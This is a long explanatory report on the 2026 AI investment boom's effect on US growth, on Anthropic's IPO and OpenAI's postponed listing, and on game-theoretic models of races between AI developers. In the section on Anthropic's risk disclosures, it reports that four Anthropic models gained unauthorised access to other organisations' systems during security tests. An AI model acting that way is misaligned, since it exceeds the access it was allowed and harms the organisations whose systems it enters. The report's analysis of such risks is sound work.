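*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. Economists disagree widely about how much of the GDP growth is due to AI.

The highest estimate comes from Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). His figure includes software unrelated to AI and does not subtract imports. Bloomberg Economics accounted for imports and estimated a contribution of about 1 percentage point to growth in the same six months (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The economy was then growing at an annual rate of about 1.6%, so AI would have supplied a little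 over half. Furman also settled on "roughly half" in an interview, Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*.

Later estimates don't agree either. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts AI's share of growth at a third. Slok put AI investment's contribution at 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). But Goldman Sachs concluded that AI added basically nothing to growth in 2025.

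Most of the disagreement is about imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), compares US investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips, and finds that the imports offset much of the investment. If a dollar of either has about the same knock-on effects, he writes, the end of the boom would have little net effect on GDP. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* objects that a net contribution of zero is an incomplete measure. An estimate based only on investment leaves out, for example, the computing that data centres sell once they are running, which counts as American output wherever the chips came from.

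None of these shares shows what the economy would have done without the boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate this. He simulated the effect of spending on data centres and their equipment above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and he assumed that 75% of it went on imports. In the simulation, the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3% since mid-2024, or less than 0.15 percentage points a year. Adding the rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%.

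This is far below Furman's earlier "half", partly because in the model the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Consistent with this, home building shrank at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, and construction of factories, offices and warehouses has fallen by more than a tenth in a year. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, notes that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026, and thinks the technology boom displaced it. Tariffs and other causes may also have contributed, but if displacement explains even some of the fall, an AI slowdown would free money, workers and electricity for other uses. Furman warns that his result comes from a single model, but it is the relevant estimate for a slowdown, and it is much smaller than headlines about half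 of all growth suggest.

### What a fall in share prices does to spending

People whose shares have gained value tend to spend a little more, and people whose shares have lost value spend a little less. Economists call this the wealth effect. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, lists it beside investment as one of the two things people could mean when they say that AI is keeping the US out of recession. Chinn looked at what would follow if the stock market did not recover from a loss of about $3 trillion by the end of the year. He relied on an estimate by Bigot and Espic, published by the Banque de France, that Americans change their annual spending by about 2.7 cents for each dollar of share wealth they gain or lose:

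$$\$3\ \text{trillion} \times 0.027 = \$81\ \text{billion}$$

Furman's figures imply a US GDP of about $33.6 trillion, and consumer spending makes up roughly two thirds of that, or $22.4 trillion. The $81 billion is about 0.36% of consumption. Consumption grew by 2.5% in the year to September, so losing that much spending would offset less than two months of growth. For consumption to stop growing, shares would have to lose about $21 trillion, seven times as much.

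The cut depends on how far shares fall and how strongly people react, so the table also includes a larger fall of $10 trillion and a weaker reaction of 2 cents per dollar.

| Fall in share values | Spending lost per dollar | Cut in consumption | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 2 cents | $60 billion | 0.3% |
| $3 trillion | 2.7 cents | $81 billion | 0.4% |
| $10 trillion | 2 cents | $200 billion | 0.9% |
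| $10 trillion | 2.7 cents | $270 billion | 1.2% |

The biggest omission from this sum is the boost to consumption that ends when shares stop rising. Bigot and Espic attribute about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumption to rising share prices. If shares merely stopped rising, that percentage point would disappear. If share gains mattered as much in 2026, a $3 trillion fall would take consumption growth from 2.5% to a little over 1%, a much bigger drop than the $81 billion alone would account for.

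The sum also leaves out knock-on effects. Shops and restaurants that lose customers lay off workers, who then spend less. Companies with low share prices find it harder to pay for new projects, and frightened lenders may cut off borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. Other omitted factors would reduce the damage. Foreign shareholders would bear part of the $3 trillion loss, some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates. Prices can also recover before households adjust their spending, as technology shares did within hours on 12 November.

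Even so, AI probably affects American growth more through the stock market than through investment. The stock market accounts for about half of the effect in Furman's model, and the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* judges it more important than investment. The economy is therefore more sensitive to what investors expect from AI than to how many data centres companies build this year.

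### How debt speeds companies up and can also stop them

Until recently, the large AI companies paid for construction almost entirely out of their own profits, so they depended little on lenders. But in late 2025, according to the New York Fed (2026), their capital expenditure began to exceed their operating cash flow, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt. Mills writes that debt now funds a third of AI capital expenditure, though the article she links to is about a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027.

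Debt makes waiting more dangerous, especially for the companies that pay the highest interest. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion at 15% to buy chips that will be useful for six years, and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over that time. It owes about $264 million a year whether or not anyone rents the chips. If they sit idle for six months, it has to find about $132 million elsewhere. A company that bought the same chips with spare cash would also lose six months of rent, but no lender could push it into bankruptcy.

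Lenders can also refuse to lend more, forcing a company to slow down even if its managers don't want to. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst whom Ma quotes, expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to finance but thinks neoclouds may have to pull back. OpenAI rents computing power from CoreWeave and Oracle, so a credit squeeze on its suppliers could limit how much it gets even if its own investors kept funding it.

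How far losses would spread depends on who made the loans. Place (2026), in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?*, reports that banks have lent enormous sums for AI construction and that their losses could reach the rest of the economy. Chipmakers and other suppliers also finance their own customers, and a panel of finance experts in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* split over whether that adds to the danger. Darrell Duffie of Stanford said it makes the system more fragile because the lenders and borrowers depend on each other. Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that when chipmakers lend to chip buyers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Parker's argument is sound for suppliers' loans, but banks were clearly lending too, since they cut back their lending in October.

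### What economists expect from a bust

Krugman, a Nobel laureate, gives the gloomiest forecast. He leaves open whether AI is a bubble, but writes that if it is, its bursting "will almost surely cause a recession". He considers the depth of that recession highly uncertain, but leans towards a worse slump than the one after the 1990s technology boom, with high unemployment for several years.

Furman's model predicts a milder slowdown. If the data-centre boom ended and the AI share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The economy would still grow, since its annual growth rate was 2.2% in the second quarter and 3.4% in the third. In the model, losing the boom does about as much harm as the boom did good. Krugman draws on the history of burst bubbles, in which defaults have often made the harm from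 the bust greater than the gains from the boom. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two forecasts. The 2026 episode can't show which view is right, because no large borrower collapsed.

Most published forecasts are closer to Furman's. Chinn says there is "a sort of consensus" that lower consumption alone would not make growth negative, but adds that a disorderly fall in markets would create uncertainty, which itself reduces spending. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, thinks a recession unlikely as long as demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data-centre projects take a long time to wind down, and technology companies have not been hiring many people whom they might then lay off. The firm expects Taiwan and Korea, which make the equipment, to suffer more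 than the United States, which imports it. In late November, though, the Wall Street Journal still called the size of the damage a "live debate", as quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026).

Yardeni believes that slower spending could prolong the boom. When money and electricity are scarce and local opposition is strong, companies have to choose their projects more carefully, so they are less likely to build data centres that nobody needs. Economists at Oxford Economics think a slower build-out would also lower inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates. Research by Federal Reserve staff supports the claim about inflation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that data centres' demand for inputs such as memory chips, along with higher software prices, has raised headline inflation.

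### A slowdown forced by lenders compared with one chosen for safety

A credit squeeze does the most harm to companies with weak finances. The October squeeze hit CoreWeave and Firmus, which are not leading developers of frontier models, while Microsoft and SpaceX could still borrow. A slowdown for safety would have to include the developers with the most capable models, several of which belong to the companies that lenders trust most. If the squeeze had lasted, those companies could have bought or rented the capacity of weaker ones, and the field might have become even smaller.

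When lenders cut back, they mainly stop new construction, and existing chips can go on training models for years. A lab short of money also has a reason to release products sooner and to cut work that brings in no revenue, which could include safety research. A slowdown caused by tight credit would end when credit became cheap again, whether or not anyone had used the time to make the models safer. If developers chose to slow down instead, they could limit the training of more capable models, go on serving customers, and decide in advance what they need to learn before they resume.

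Its economic cost would probably also be modest, at least at first. Furman modelled two scenarios that approximate this choice. If data-centre spending levels off at the rate it is on track to reach by the end of 2026, GDP would be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom. If spending instead keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, GDP would be about 0.7% higher. Levelling off would therefore cost about a quarter of one percent of GDP, or about $84 billion a year at the economy's current size. A $3 trillion fall in share prices would also reduce consumption by a similar amount.

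Neither figure includes a banking crisis, which a sudden, badly explained halt could cause as easily as a loss of confidence could. Both also leave out the productivity gains from AI that a slowdown would postpone. Carollo and colleagues find these gains small so far but expect them to become large and lasting. If they are right, the delay to those gains would be the main economic cost of a long slowdown, much larger than the lost investment spending.

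## Stock-market listings: OpenAI postpones, Anthropic files

A company can raise money from the public by listing its shares on a stock exchange through an initial public offering, or IPO. OpenAI and Anthropic both began this process in June 2026, when each gave US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to investors. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as the reason.

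### What the two companies did

In a September interview with Fortune, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He called it an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO and said OpenAI still had a lot to do on safety, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and cooperation between the industry and governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also backed a slower pace of AI development that month.

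Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Two weeks later it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The final price was reportedly $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any IPO on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

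*Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) gives a higher total. The difference is probably about $12 billion from the banks' option to sell 15% more shares, plus the $26 billion that chip companies put in (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*). The shares lost more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider fall in AI shares.

### Other explanations for OpenAI's delay

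OpenAI hinted at a long wait three months before Altman gave safety as the reason. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's 8 June statement, which announced the confidential draft, left the timing open and said "it may be a while". Either OpenAI already had the same safety concerns in June, or something else was also delaying the listing.

Market conditions may have contributed to OpenAI's postponement. Lending to AI companies had shrunk by September, and according to Parekh, the valuation discussed for Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before the company settled on a range. But SpaceX had listed in June, and in November, with technology shares falling, Anthropic still told investors to expect a price at the top of its range or higher, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026). Altman couldn't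 have known that in September, so a weak market could have made him cautious, but OpenAI could probably have found buyers for its shares.

OpenAI may also have postponed its listing to keep its accounts private. Its compute budget for 2026 was more than twice its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and a prospectus would have revealed the size of the gap. But a company short of money has more reason to list. Weak products are a poor explanation, because Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it was Anthropic that struggled in the third quarter, partly because OpenAI's new model was so good.

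*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the days before the interview. Those fears would also have made selling shares awkward, whatever Altman believed about the risks, so his stated reason for the delay may be both sincere and commercially convenient.

Postponing the listing did not delay any model. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that autumn. At most, staying private makes it easier for OpenAI to slow down later.

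### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic took in about twelve times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. The table uses figures from the amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
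|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | –$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

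The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that is an accounting loss. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and had to revalue them as its shares rose in value. By his reading, the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in those six months, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO.

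Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly the next two decades, far more than it has in cash. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $121 billion will go to Google's cloud division, equal to a fifth of the backlog Alphabet reported in September.

Anthropic tells investors that its market is nearly the whole economy. In its prospectus, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company predicts that AI will change every sector more than electricity or the internet did. Buyers at $83 a share paid about 22 times annualised revenue, so they are counting on that change to bring a good deal of growth.

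### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic's IPO filing contains 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It also says the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

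Anthropic says less about what it would give up to avoid those risks. It tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In the amended filing, it says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. That would trigger additional rules under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for matching safeguards to what its models can do.

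Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. He also finds that Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. In February, Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause alone. But a month after Mowshowitz wrote, it delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, so his conclusion doesn't hold for short delays.

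The prospectus also describes a case in which restricting the use of its models was expensive for Anthropic. The company refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have disagreed over that label. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere, even if it wins.

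### How a listing changes the cost of slowing down

Listed companies in the United States normally publish results every quarter, so investors can see the cost of a slowdown within months. If Anthropic's revenue had not grown in the third quarter, the company would have taken in $5.4 billion less and, with the same costs, made an operating loss of about $6 billion. A listed company has to explain a quarter like that to the public, not just to the limited number of large investors a private company has, and its share price responds the same day.

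Investors will not always punish caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its training delay on 30 November. Investors may have thought better security was worth a six-week delay, or expected the company to go on selling its existing models. One day's trading after the announcement of a short delay is weak evidence of how they would respond to a long one, especially if a rival released a better model during it.

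Employees who own shares feel the same pressure. At the IPO valuation, a 10% fall in the share price would cut the company's value by $150 billion, and staff would bear part of the loss. They can watch the value of their shares every day, whereas a private company's share price usually changes only when it raises money or arranges a share sale.

Private companies also face this pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman while employees were waiting to sell some of their shares at a high valuation. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's silence were also major reasons for the threat, but the board could not keep him out even though it had full legal control.

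Going public also exposes a company to lawsuits. Shareholders often sue when the share price drops sharply, claiming that managers misled them. Anthropic's long list of warnings gives it some protection, since it can point out that it told buyers what might happen. The threat of lawsuits also gives it a reason to be careful, because shareholders could sue after a serious accident if it had overstated its safety measures.

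A listing makes it easier to raise money. Anthropic has more than $200 billion from its earlier cash and the IPO, enough to survive several quarters without growth. It could also let some of its expensive short-term compute contracts lapse if it trained less. But it can meet its $895 billion of commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. The IPO money therefore makes a short pause affordable, but it also helps pay for an expansion that would make a long pause harder.

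### Legal protections and their limits

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company can get into legal trouble for putting the public ahead of shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

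This status lets directors choose caution but rarely requires it. Experts cited in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. There is little precedent, because the public benefit corporations already listed, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are all far smaller.

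Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's valuation would be worth $30 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Going public has therefore made it much easier for investors to challenge Anthropic's directors in court, whether they think the directors care too little about safety or too much. Such suits would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it.

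Voting rights protect Anthropic's management more firmly. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status might put some investors off, but Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had asked.

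However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. If the Trust wanted to halt a profitable project, the people able to overrule it would include those with the most to lose from a fall in the share price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. The arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders well from shareholders who want them to go faster, but offers much less protection if the leaders themselves want to go too fast.

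OpenAI's safeguards are stricter on paper. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the company's directors, and one of its committees can block a model's release on safety grounds. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only its mission, not profits, when deciding safety and security questions. But at the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members. The Foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it had a large financial interest in the company's success.

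### The "not a safe AI company" statement

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticise Anthropic for dropping the promise in February. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers, and people who want AI to advance faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

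If Mowshowitz is right that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's main business plan, the company's prospectus supports much of the factual charge. Whether that makes Anthropic unsafe depends partly on what would happen if it stopped. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay of 30 November that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Critics have good reason to want more than that assurance, since Anthropic's leaders would decide when to stop, and they now run a company whose value depends on continuing.

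## A worked model of a race between developers

Amodei's case against a pause depends on what others would do during it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when that reasoning holds. It holds in only some of the situations that people call a race, and which situation developers are in can depend on how dangerous racing is.

### Two payoff tables

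Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down. To make slowing down the better choice, the payoffs have to change, for example through a fine of more than 1 for racing.

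Now suppose that racing by either developer brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Every payoff that involves racing halves:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A now does better by slowing down if B slows down, since 3 is more than 2, but still does better by racing if B races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who each leave to chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so A slows down if *p* is more than one third. With a 30% chance of disaster, A would have to be 78% sure that B will slow down. If the chance of disaster is below 25%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

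Much of the disagreement about whether AI developers are trapped therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous racing is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the usual case for racing, which they present as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing underrate the risks and may overrate the prize. They also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect left out of a table in which both sides choose at the same time.

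The lab heads' statements don't settle which table applies. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). But in both tables, each developer prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race. The tables differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had already slowed down and it could still get away with racing, which neither man addressed.

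### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Real developers can choose whether to race and how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the second choice, and later work on AI races still builds on that model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Whatever precautions the other teams took, the winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to its own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

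A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case to work through is one in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Let the leader be a distance *D* ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its score is *c* − *s*. The rival has capability *c* − *D*, so it matches that score by choosing safety *s* − *D*, and with a sliver less safety it wins. Undercutting the leader in this way gives the rival an expected payoff of almost exactly *s* − *D*. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). So the rival undercuts only if

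$$s - D > s(1-e), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking this, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{e}\right),$$

which is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of *D* = 0.3 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the rival's calculation looks like this:

| Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it undercuts | Rival's payoff if it doesn't | Rival's choice |
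|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 | undercut |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.35 | undercut |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | let the leader win |

The leader settles at a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If its lead were half as long, at 0.15, it would settle at 0.3 and the risk would be 70%. It would settle at complete safety only if its lead were at least 0.5.

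The team in second place never wins, but it determines how dangerous the race is. The leader would choose complete safety if it were alone, and gives up some safety only to stop the second team from overtaking it. Doubling the enmity has the same effect as halving the lead, because only the ratio of the two matters.

*D* measures the lead in units of safety, not months. It is the amount of extra caution the leader could take and still tie with a rival. Nobody knows how to convert the lead of a real company or country into those units, so the 40% and 70% are illustrations of the mechanism, not predictions about any actual lab.

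### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance decide how capable each team is, with every value from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so extra teams shorten the typical lead. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

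| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

On these numbers, going from two teams to five raises the risk by at least 25 percentage points. That is a reason to prefer a small field like the present one, whatever other harm concentration does. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak.

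The columns show that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, the result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues most. Teams that know they are nearly level compete hardest. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose its level of safety for the average case. The risk is always lowest when no team knows anything, but teams knowing only their own capability can be more or less dangerous than everyone knowing everything. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public.

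*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and has to decide whether to publish it. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests that the lab is further ahead than others thought. If dangerous findings come mostly from advanced labs, a rival will sometimes speed up even though it believes the warning. The most advanced labs have the most to lose when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying labs to report would produce more warnings, but each one would be more likely to speed up a rival.

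Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Public records can't show whether this changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has described starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In Ding's model, a lab's voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if its only reward for giving them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, because it then gives a warning only when the protection outweighs the acceleration of the race.

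### Whether the first to finish takes everything

The risk can depend heavily on how bad it is to lose to a rival. With a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70% if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) and 40% if it is half as bad. At *e* = 0.3 the risk falls to zero, because the rival no longer gains enough from winning to justify the danger.

Some evidence suggests that second place in AI is worth a good deal. Google's quick recovery in autumn 2026 shows that a company can survive being behind for a while, at least if it has advertising profits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the pace of change in people and organisations will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs would still have to go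 through years of clinical trials. The paper does not discuss races, but if it is right, a lab that reached a capability six months late would find most of its uses still unclaimed.

Recursive self-improvement could undo this by letting a short lead grow until nobody could catch up. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and plan to measure it. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Anthropic, however, has warned investors that such an acceleration may be close. A lab that expects this will act as if the winner takes almost everything, even if its expectation is wrong.

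In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much a commercial prize matters in a race between AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

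| Situation | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, head starts count half as much | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, a lottery decides the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

Even with a lottery, the three labs go faster than they would under a common rule, because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for the group. But most of the drop in risk comes from removing the reward for being early.

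The absolute numbers deserve little weight, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that three labs would race at exactly that speed. The share of the danger due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. The prize is a large cause either way, so anything that makes second place more comfortable should make the race safer.

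Gan concludes from the same reasoning that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real labs publish late and keep a lot private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so actual open releases would slow them less.

### Whether safety always costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety from its capability, one for one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that this is because meeting higher technical standards takes resources, which slows a team down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the commercial version of this tradeoff, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

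The trade-off between safety and competitiveness is often less strict than this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety. Businesses that let AI agents work on their systems want agents that follow instructions, so some safety work helps sell the product.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let each unit of safety cost only *k* units of speed, so that the highest *c* − *ks* wins. The rival now has to cut its safety by *D*/*k* to make up the gap, and the leader can afford

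$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{ke}\right).$$

With the short lead of 0.15 and enmity of 0.5, halving the cost of safety (*k* = 0.5) raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and cuts the risk from 70% to 40%. Doubling the lead would have the same effect. At *k* = 0.3, the leader can adopt complete safety. Research that lowers the cost of safety therefore makes precautions easier to take and also removes the rival's reason to skip them.

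Gan's model is less encouraging because a lab can speed up without dropping its precautions, by moving chips from serving customers to research. If a rule made every lab use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the three racing labs would raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

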